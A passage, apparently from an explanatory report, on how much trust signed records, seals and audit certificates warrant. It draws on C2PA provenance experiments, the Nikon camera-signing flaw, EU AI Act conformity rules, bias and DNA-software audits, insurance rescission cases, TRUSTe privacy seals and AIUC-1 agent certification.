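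The added trust also went beyond what the labels covered. The credibility score combined ratings of how accurate, fair and unbiased the pictures were. A date and place can support a picture's accuracy, but they are weak evidence that an editor chose it fairly. Participants also reported more general trust in the outlet's information, although the labels described only its pictures.

Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels, which Trattner and colleagues see as an opportunity for them to build trust. That is good if the public has underrated an outlet, but an unreliable outlet could presumably gain in the same way by attaching accurate records to its photographs.

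### Honest pictures with faulty records

To test whether a mark improves people's judgement, an experiment must include some items that deserve belief and some that don't. Feng and colleagues included both. They asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate nine pictures and videos in an imitation of Twitter, then to rate them again with C2PA information added. Participants rated their trust in each item and their agreement with a claim about it from 1 to 5.

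The information helped people recognise deceptive pictures made by combining several images. Trust in these pictures fell by about 0.7 points, and belief in the claims fell by about 0.9. The records showed the original images, so participants had good reason to change their minds.

About half the participants also saw some faulty records. An "incomplete" record means someone edited the file with a program that didn't update its history. An "invalid" record means someone tampered with the history. When an honest item had an incomplete record, belief in its true claim fell by 0.45 points. When the record was invalid, belief fell by 1.24 points and trust by 1.14.

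These before-and-after figures could partly reflect the effect of rating everything twice. However, one honest news article had an invalid record for some participants and a normal one for others. Belief fell by 1.16 points more among those who saw the invalid record, so the record itself affected belief. Only two of the nine items had an invalid record, so the size of the effect may differ for other material.

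Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Participants' comments support this. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source", although a record can be incomplete because an honest photographer used old software. Participants rated their understanding of the new features at 4.11 out of 5 on average.

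Losing trust in a picture with an invalid record is easier to defend, because participants didn't know that the picture was accurate, and tampering is a fair reason for suspicion. But someone who wanted to discredit an accurate photograph could exploit a reaction this strong by spreading a copy with a damaged record.

### Labels on AI-generated pictures

Platforms including Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn use C2PA records to help identify AI-generated pictures, which they can then label. Experiments on these labels usually add the label's text to a picture without any cryptography, so they test how people respond to the text, not to a signature. They are still useful here because they also measure what people infer from a missing label.

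In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six real photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Everyone rated whether the events shown had really happened.

Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations). The two wordings worked equally well, which suggests that people reacted mainly to the presence of a warning. Labels also made unlabelled pictures seem slightly more authentic, by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations). This is called the implied authenticity effect. People seem to assume that a platform would have labelled a picture if it were fake.

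Labels may lead people to believe fakes that the platform has missed, but the experiment gives only weak evidence of this. When real photographs and unlabelled AI pictures were considered separately, the increase in belief was statistically significant for the photographs (0.024), where it made people more accurate, but not for the AI pictures (0.011). Even if it were 0.019 for the AI pictures too, labels would reduce average belief in fakes as long as the platform labelled more than about one in six. That assumes the effect stays the same however many fakes are labelled, which nobody has shown.

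*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 1,354 people in the US and the EU, found more serious side effects. Participants saw 24 posts and judged whether each post's claim was true. Some saw no labels, some saw labels on every AI-generated picture, and some saw labels of which a third were wrong or missing. The table compares people who saw labels with those who didn't.

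| Picture | Claim | Correct answers with labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Real photograph | False | Fewer |
| Real photograph | True | No clear change |

People treated the label as a clue to whether the claim was true, although it showed only how the picture was made. The label helped a little with false claims that had AI pictures, which people rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But errors on other claims outweighed this benefit. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where 0 is guessing. For someone who favours neither answer, this is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%.

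The overall loss is tiny and barely statistically significant. The instructions told participants to look for false claims, which may have contributed to the loss by making any label seem like a hint. The researchers also wrote new captions for the true claims with AI pictures because they found too few real examples. The pattern across the four kinds of post is more convincing than the overall score.

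The survey provides little support for Höltervennhoff's suggested explanation that AI labels may make people more sceptical in general (quoted in Koltermann, 2026, *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*). Participants' overall tendency to answer "false" didn't change significantly, and they became more willing to believe false claims that were accompanied by real photographs.

People's opinions of the labels did not reliably predict the labels' effects. About three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. Among participants whose labels were all correct, 67% still thought some AI pictures had no label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people relied on the labels despite such doubts.

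### A valid signature on a picture the camera never took

The participants in these experiments misread labels, but even a careful reader can be misled if the signed record is false. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work demands "a high level of trustworthiness". Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

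heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he didn't have to break the cryptography. The camera's genuine key signed the picture, and nobody altered the record afterwards. The failure was at step 3 of the six-step inference, because the statement that the camera had captured the picture was false.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The company told customers that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. This was the right decision, but it removed proof of origin from early customers' genuine photographs as well as from the fakes.

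PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that some checking tools kept accepting Horshack's picture because they didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When a user turned that check on, the picture failed. A member of the public who saw only "valid" would have had no obvious way to know that the tool had skipped a check.

The practical damage was probably small. heise online's *Photo news* notes that few people were using C2PA and that the full extent of the problem took weeks to emerge. It recommends that manufacturers test one another's camera software for such flaws, which would give C2PA something like the independent verifiers in the claimant model. The service was still unavailable a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

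### What carries over to AI audit marks

People take a narrow mark as evidence of something broader, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI audits. They took an encrypted connection as evidence that a shop was honest, and a picture's history as evidence that a claim was true. Houston and Taylor's students misread the WebTrust seal in a similar way. Parents will probably make the same mistake with a tick that certifies a low toxicity rate.

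People may also misread a failed check. If Northgate's certificate had a technical fault, parents could see a red "invalid" on the vendor's website and conclude that the assistant was abusive, even though its toxicity rate hadn't changed. A vendor that feared this reaction would have a reason to hide failed checks, including those that deserved attention.

The implied authenticity effect may work in reverse for audit marks, though none of these experiments tested this. Pictures without an "AI-generated" label seem more authentic because the label is a warning. An audit mark reassures people, so they may see assistants without one as less safe, including safe ones from small firms that can't afford an audit.

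The same reasoning applies to any mark, not only the padlock. How much a tick should reassure a parent depends on how much more often safe assistants have it than unsafe ones. If any vendor can get the tick by paying for an easy test, it should reassure the parent very little, however secure the signature.

The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over. Someone scrolling through social media may give a post a few seconds, while a school authority can spend weeks on a purchase and ask an expert for help. People can also use their own knowledge to judge whether a pictured event is plausible, but they can't tell an assistant's toxicity rate by looking at it, so they could rely more on an audit mark than on a picture's label.

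To test audit marks directly, researchers could measure the toxicity rates of several assistants on fresh prompts, give parents signed records for some of them, and ask the parents to estimate how many of 1,000 replies from each assistant would be toxic. The assistants would have to include bad ones with valid records, such as one that had passed an unrealistically easy test. The added trust would be warranted if the records made parents' estimates more accurate. If parents instead gave lower estimates for every assistant with a record, the mark would be raising trust without improving judgement.

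## What regulators and statutes take certificates to mean

Parents can interpret a green tick however they like, but the law often specifies in advance what a court or regulator must infer from a signed document. Suppose the homework assistant gives a pupil dangerous advice, her family sues, and the vendor presents a certificate in court. The law could give that certificate any of three effects.

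| Legal effect | The vendor's position | What the family can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The court may take the certificate into account | Argue that it deserves little weight |
| Presumption of compliance | The court must assume that the vendor met the rules the certificate covers | Prove that the vendor broke them |
| Protection from liability | The vendor has a defence even if its product caused the harm | Show that the protection does not apply, or sue someone else |

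A digital signature mainly helps with the first of these, because it makes the document's origin hard to dispute. The EU's eIDAS regulation goes further for a "qualified electronic seal", an organisation's signature that meets strict technical rules. Courts must presume that the sealed data are intact and came from the named organisation, which are steps 1 and 2 of the six-step inference. The presumption does not cover whether the data are true.

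### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III. An assistant that only explains homework is probably not high-risk. But it would probably become so if the vendor added a feature that marks pupils' work for the school, since Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes.

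Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Sometimes the check involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the work. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, as amended this year. A "harmonised standard" is a European standard that the Commission has formally accepted as a way to meet the law.

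| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1: biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
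| AI in products under existing EU safety law | Whoever that law requires; makers who may assess their own products must also have applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal in July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. If a type of system is already on sale when the rules begin to apply, it can stay on sale without an assessment until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are covered by separate rules.

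For the marking feature, the vendor would assess itself under *Annex VI* of the Act, reproduced on euaiact.com (2024), and no outsider would have to repeat a test. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, uses its technical documentation to judge whether the product meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and plans for monitoring the product match the documentation.

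Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, classify this as an internal audit without independence. They point out that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits every year. They also want researchers and civil society groups to have access to high-risk models and data.

The best defence of self-assessment is that few outside bodies are ready to do the assessments. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas later, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether those bodies have the capacity. That is a reasonable way to phase in outside checks, but until the Commission uses this power, a school buying an AI system to mark students' work will depend on the seller's judgement and on whatever regulators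 find afterwards.

### The provider's declaration and the CE marking

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the declaration to be machine-readable, identify the system and state that it meets the requirements. The provider keeps it for ten years and gives a copy to national authorities on request. The Act's list of what the declaration must contain, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility".

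The declaration is still only the vendor's word, but drawing it up makes the vendor legally responsible for compliance, which Northgate's record does not do. An authority that finds a breach therefore knows whom to pursue.

The provider also adds the CE marking, which appears on toys and phone chargers too. The European Commission's *Article 48* allows a digital marking on systems supplied digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number must follow the letters. An AI system that grades schoolwork would normally have no number, because no notified body is involved. A parent who sees "CE" may well think that an official has approved the product, although the vendor assessed it and applied the marking itself.

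Unlike many signed records, the Act deals with later changes to the system. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The vendor would be the first to decide whether a new model is a substantial modification, so the school should ask for that decision in writing.

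Compliance also does not establish that a system is safe. Article 82 of the Act allows authorities to act against a system that meets all the requirements but still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate for this standard does not create a presumption that a vendor complies with the AI Act, though the vendor might reasonably expect it to.

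The presumption applies only after a formal procedure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, they write it, and the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the presumption requires this publication. It applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

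ISO/IEC 42001 has not been through this procedure for the AI Act. adamleonsmith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final law. It is built around an organisation's own objectives and management of AI, whereas the Act sets requirements for particular systems to protect the people they affect. The "EN" in the title BS EN ISO/IEC 42001 marks its adoption as a European standard, but without a reference in the Official Journal it creates no presumption of conformity.

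The certificate can still be useful evidence that a vendor has working procedures. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* says companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system to the Act's obligations. They would then have to fill any gaps.

EN 18286, the standard BSI describes, is the only one so far to complete the procedure. It covers the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. The other standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. A vendor that follows EN 18286 can therefore expect a presumption about its procedures, but not about the accuracy of its AI marker or the suitability of its training data.

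Even specialists can be loose about the presumption of conformity. In July, BSI described EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard's reference did not appear in the Official Journal until three months later, and the presumption covers one duty, not the whole Act.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can instead sign a code of practice. The Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament briefing, it brings no presumption of conformity. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited.

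In one case, a signed declaration under another law can help establish compliance with part of the AI Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. If a high-risk AI system meets them, and the maker's declaration under that law demonstrates the level of security that the AI Act requires, authorities must treat the system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only to security, so it would not help a vendor whose AI marker gave unfair grades.

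Because these standards have legal force, it matters who writes them and how openly. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency about how they are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

### What the breast-implant certifier had agreed to check

A notified body's involvement is better evidence than a provider's word, but only for what the body checks. The EU Court of Justice considered this in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants in Germany in 2008. Their French maker, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold its products with the CE marking, and TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that assessed its quality system. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been using industrial silicone. Schmitt had her implants removed and sought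 €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland.

She argued that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The court held that the law on medical devices at the time imposed no general duty to examine business records, make surprise visits or test the implants. TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, review the design documents and make periodic inspections. If it had evidence that an implant might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

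A patient could easily have taken the CE marking and the certifier's number to mean that someone had tested the silicone. But the certificate covered PIP's quality system and the design on file. The six-step inference fails at step 4 here, because PIP was selling a different product from the one the certifier had assessed.

The court said the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but left the question of when a careless certifier must compensate them to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, which now require notified bodies to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

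A notified body assessing an AI system under the AI Act has wider powers than TÜV Rheinland's basic duties required. It can get access to the training and test data where relevant, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. The Act also requires periodic audits but does not specifically require surprise ones, so a biometrics company could still prepare for an audit as PIP did.

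### The US software attestation form

Signing a document can also increase the signer's liability. In 2024 the US government introduced a secure-software attestation form for companies whose software federal agencies use. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, declared that the company consistently followed certain practices:

- It developed and built the software in secure environments.
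- It made a good-faith effort to keep its supply chain of source code trustworthy.
- It kept provenance records for its own code and for outside components, as far as feasible.
- It used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities.

None of these is a promise that the software is free of flaws, or of poisoned components like LiteLLM's.

The form included a warning that a deliberately false declaration could be a crime under the federal law on false statements. A company could also face a civil claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. These penalties give a signer more reason to check than the loss of reputation that Northgate risks. But prosecutors would first have to learn that the form was false, and companies did not have to submit supporting evidence with it, though agencies could ask for some. In January 2025 President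 Biden ordered officials to draft rules that would make suppliers submit evidence for checking. President Trump cancelled that plan in June.

In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, arguing that it had put paperwork ahead of security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still use the form. The criticism has some merit, since signing a form does not secure a build. But the change also removed a uniform declaration that made executives answerable for their companies' practices, and an agency that asks for nothing in its place will have less evidence than before.

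### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the statement "this tool has passed its bias audit" has no clear meaning. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with the audit rule, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

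Compliance is also hard to check from outside. In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether a tool is within its scope. The researchers therefore could not tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the law, a situation they called "null compliance".

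New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Those cases are unconfirmed, but so large a difference suggests that the city's checks missed a good deal. The department had also received only two complaints in about two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who never learn about a tool have no reason to complain.

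### DNA software that met its standard

A detailed standard should prevent some of these problems, but it can still be easy to satisfy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which US crime laboratories use to analyse mixtures of DNA. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000, for example, means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did.

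Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for those tests. Jin and colleagues think the standard's main purpose is to establish limits, so that everyone knows which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably. They compared the standard with five published audits of STRmix, a leading program, and judged that all five could count as compliant. None of the audits used the errors it found to limit the types of sample the laboratory would analyse.

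The first gaps were in what the laboratories tested. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter the estimate into the software. Two of the audits used the true number, which an analyst in a real case would not know. In another, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The standard requires laboratories to evaluate what users enter, but not to measure how users' mistakes affect the accuracy of the results.

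The audits also did not clearly define failure. One reported false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not stated an acceptable rate beforehand. Jin and colleagues trace the problem partly to verbs such as "address" and "consider" in the standard. A laboratory can "address" accuracy by reporting a number without deciding whether it is good enough.

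Compliance can help prosecutors get the evidence admitted in court. In *United States v. Anderson*, a judge found that one such program complied with the relevant standards and that this "weighs in favor of admissibility". The jury still decides how much weight to give admitted evidence, so compliance has a much weaker legal effect than a presumption of guilt or accuracy. But a judge may take compliance to mean that the laboratory has established the conditions under which the software works.

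Clear limits affect how judges rule. In two other federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. If an audit sets no such range, the defence cannot make that argument.

The study has limits. The researchers read every ambiguous requirement as leniently as possible, so a strict inspector might have failed some of the audits. Only one laboratory claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the audits were older than the standard. Five reports on one program can't represent the 91 US laboratories that use it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them experience but may also bias them. Their criticism of the standard's wording is the strongest part, because anyone can check that the standard never requires a laboratory to define acceptable performance.

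For Northgate, the equivalent would be a standard requiring it to "address toxicity". Northgate could sign an accurate record of 2.4%, or of 24%, and truthfully say it complied. A regulator that wanted the record to support a decision would have to specify the kinds of conversation to test, require a limit in advance, and state what must happen if the assistant exceeds it.

### Legal protection for certified developers

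Some proposals would give certificates the strongest of the three legal effects. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. As introduced, it would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if their system was certified at the time of the harm. The bill stalled in committee that year. The idea has since spread to proposals in other states, often under the name "independent verification organisations".

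Supporters, including the non-profit Fathom, argue that developers need a reason to accept outside scrutiny that no law requires. Legal protection is a strong incentive, and specialist verifiers could update their tests faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Developers would also gain some certainty. Courts have rarely had to decide what reasonable care means for an AI model, so a careful company can't easily know whether it has done enough.

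The danger is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. If every certificate brings the same protection, developers have a reason to look for the easiest examination, and verifiers have a reason to offer it. The accountants who complained about fast, cheap SOC 2 reports described a similar market. A state could inspect verifiers and withdraw approval from lax ones, but New York City's experience shows that an agency with such duties can perform them poorly.

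Protection from liability also changes who pays for a mistake. Schmitt failed to recover money from the certifier, but PIP's certificate did not protect PIP from patients' claims. Under SB 813 as introduced, a certificate could have defeated a claim against the developer. If the homework assistant's verifier had tested only short, polite questions, an injured pupil's family might have borne the cost.

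A milder version would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. This keeps much of the incentive, because the developer starts with an advantage in court. The injured person could still show that the test was too easy, that the vendor had changed the model, or that the developer knew about a danger the verifier had missed. The case for a presumption is much stronger than the case for immunity, because most current tests establish little about behaviour in use. Even a presumption should cover only the risks that the verifier tested, so that a certificate for low toxicity gives the vendor no advantage when a family sues over leaked messages.

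## What a certificate tells an insurer

Even if a certificate brings no legal protection, the homework assistant's vendor can buy insurance to pay claims like the injured pupil's. The insurer must decide whether Northgate's record justifies a lower premium. This is a narrower question than the school's, since the insurer needs to know whether vendors with such records cost less in claims than vendors without them. A low toxicity rate could matter a great deal to parents but hardly at all to an insurer whose biggest payouts are for leaked data.

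### How signed statements enter underwriting

Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price. They can use a signed statement to help set that price. If vendors with toxicity rates below 3% have made half as many claims as other vendors, the insurer can charge them less, even if nobody knows why they claim less.

A statement can also be a representation, something the applicant tells the insurer to get the policy. If it is false, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. The broker Lockton explains the US rules in *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. The false statement must be material, which depends mainly on whether the underwriter would have accepted the risk knowing the truth. It need not be deliberately false or related to the claim.

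An error in Northgate's record would not automatically be a misrepresentation by the vendor, because the record is Northgate's own statement. It would probably become one if the vendor repeated the wrong figure on its application form.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

In 2022, Travelers, a large US insurer, sued to rescind a policy it had issued to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees. The dispute was about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

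ICS signed two documents when it applied for cyber insurance, and Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* quotes the questions. On the application, ICS answered "yes" when asked whether it required multi-factor authentication (MFA) "for administrative or privileged access". On a separate "attestation", which here meant a customer's signed answers about itself, ICS answered "yes" for "All internal & remote admin access to organization's endpoints/servers". Farella Braun + Martel's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage* (2022) reports that the chief executive signed this form, which also covered email, remote access and backups.

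The policy began on 4 April with $1 million of cover. In May, attackers got into an ICS server and installed ransomware. Travelers investigated and alleged in its complaint that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). Travelers refunded the premium and, on 6 July, asked a federal court to rescind the policy.

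The case ended by agreement seven weeks later, so the court never had to decide whether ICS's answers were false. In a joint filing quoted by Insurance Journal (2022), the two companies asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception". Nobody could claim under it for past, present or future losses, and each side paid its own costs.

Travelers might have had more trouble at a trial. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022) said the insurer's case looked strong, but Taft, a law firm, listed weaknesses. The application question did not mention servers. A password plus a security badge for the server room might count as MFA. The signers had vouched for the answers only to the best of their knowledge and belief, so under Illinois law Travelers might have had to prove that they knew the answers were false. This last objection is the most serious, because the attestation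 did mention servers, which weakens the first. Still, insurers can win contested cases. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025) reports one in which an Illinois court let the insurer Berkley rescind a policy over statements in a renewal application.

If Travelers was right, the six-step inference failed at step 3. A cryptographic signature on the form would not have helped, because nobody disputed who had signed it. A signed export of ICS's login settings could have exposed the gap before the policy began. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to validate such attestations is costly for both parties. Here, ICS lost its cover when it needed it, and Travelers had to pay for a lawsuit over a claim it could have checked in March.

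Rescission also hurts people who never saw the application. If the homework assistant's vendor tells the school that it is insured, the school is relying on the answers the vendor gave its insurer.

### What a genuine pass is worth

An insurer that wants better evidence than the applicant's word can ask for an audit. Suppose that 70% of AI systems are acceptable risks, and that an audit passes 95% of the acceptable systems and 40% of the unacceptable ones. The chance that a system with a genuine pass is acceptable is:

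`(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 85%`

If passes were unsigned, vendors could forge them. The table gives the results for 2,000 audited systems, including a case in which vendors show the insurer forged passes for half of the systems that fail.

| Case | Acceptable systems showing a pass | Unacceptable systems showing a pass | Chance that a system showing a pass is acceptable |
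|---|---|---|---|
| Signed passes; 70% of applicants acceptable | 1,330 | 240 | 85% |
| Unsigned passes; half of failures forge one | 1,365 | 420 | 76% |
| Signed passes; 50% of applicants acceptable | 950 | 400 | 70% |

Checking the signature raises the insurer's confidence that the system is acceptable from 76% to 85%. The remaining 15% doubt exists because the audit passes some unacceptable systems. A signature adds more confidence when the audit is stricter. If the audit passed only 10% of unacceptable systems, confidence would be 96% for a genuine pass, compared with 81% if vendors could forge passes as before.

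To turn these chances into a price, suppose an acceptable system costs the insurer $10,000 a year in claims on average, and an unacceptable one $100,000. With no audit, the insurer should expect to pay $37,000 a year per system. With a genuine pass, it should expect to pay about $23,800, so it could cut the premium by about a third.

That discount assumes that vendors who seek certificates are typical of the market, but a vendor with a poor reputation may have more to gain from a certificate than one that buyers already trust. Economists call this adverse selection, where the worst risks are the most eager to sign up. If only half of the applicants are acceptable, a genuine pass raises the chance that an applicant is acceptable from 50% to 70%, which is no better than the market average. The expected cost is then about $36,700, so an insurer that gave the discount would undercharge by about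 $12,900 a year on every policy. The audit would still reject most of the unacceptable applicants, but an insurer would find almost no difference between certified and uncertified systems.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this effect in website privacy seals, of which TRUSTe was the best-known issuer. Edelman's test relies on the same arithmetic, since a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones.

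He compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
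| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This is worse than the invented case, where a pass was uninformative. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that had downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more closely, seems to have done better, but only three sites with its seal were bad, and its advantage was not statistically significant.

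There are fair objections to the study. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site could send, so SiteAdvisor was partly testing things the seal did not cover. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. TRUSTe (2006), replying to an early version, said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy. It added that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that all the others had to make changes first.

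The objection about scope defends TRUSTe against the charge that its seals were false, but an insurer that had to pay spyware claims would still lose money by giving a discount for the seal. Edelman couldn't tell whether bad sites applied more often or passed too easily, because he had no list of rejected applicants. TRUSTe's own figures suggest that its test was a weak filter, since 88% of applicants passed. The changes TRUSTe required of applicants might matter more to an insurer, because a certificate can reduce losses by making vendors fix problems, even if it is poor at telling good vendors from bad ones.

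The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later acted against TRUSTe over a different failing. TRUSTe had promised to review every certified company once a year, but the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) alleges that it skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. During those years, clients' seals linked to a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the company's name, the seals it held and their validity dates. Visitors could use this page, like WebTrust's VeriSign page, to detect copied seals, but not to check whether TRUSTe had done the annual review.

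TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process, according to FTC (2015). Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* reports that TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing and put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total. The complaint does not confirm Edelman's figures, because it has no data on whether the unreviewed companies behaved worse than the others. But it gives insurers a reason to ask for the date of the last completed review as well as the certificate's expiry date.

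### AIUC-1 and the policies linked to it

Insurers have begun to link policies for AI agents to audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AICPA's partner in its planned AI certification, launched publicly in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would offer a standard called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is. AIUC claims that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

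The vendor first chooses which agents to submit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps fix them, a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Repeated testing is an advantage over a single signed score because vendors change their models often.

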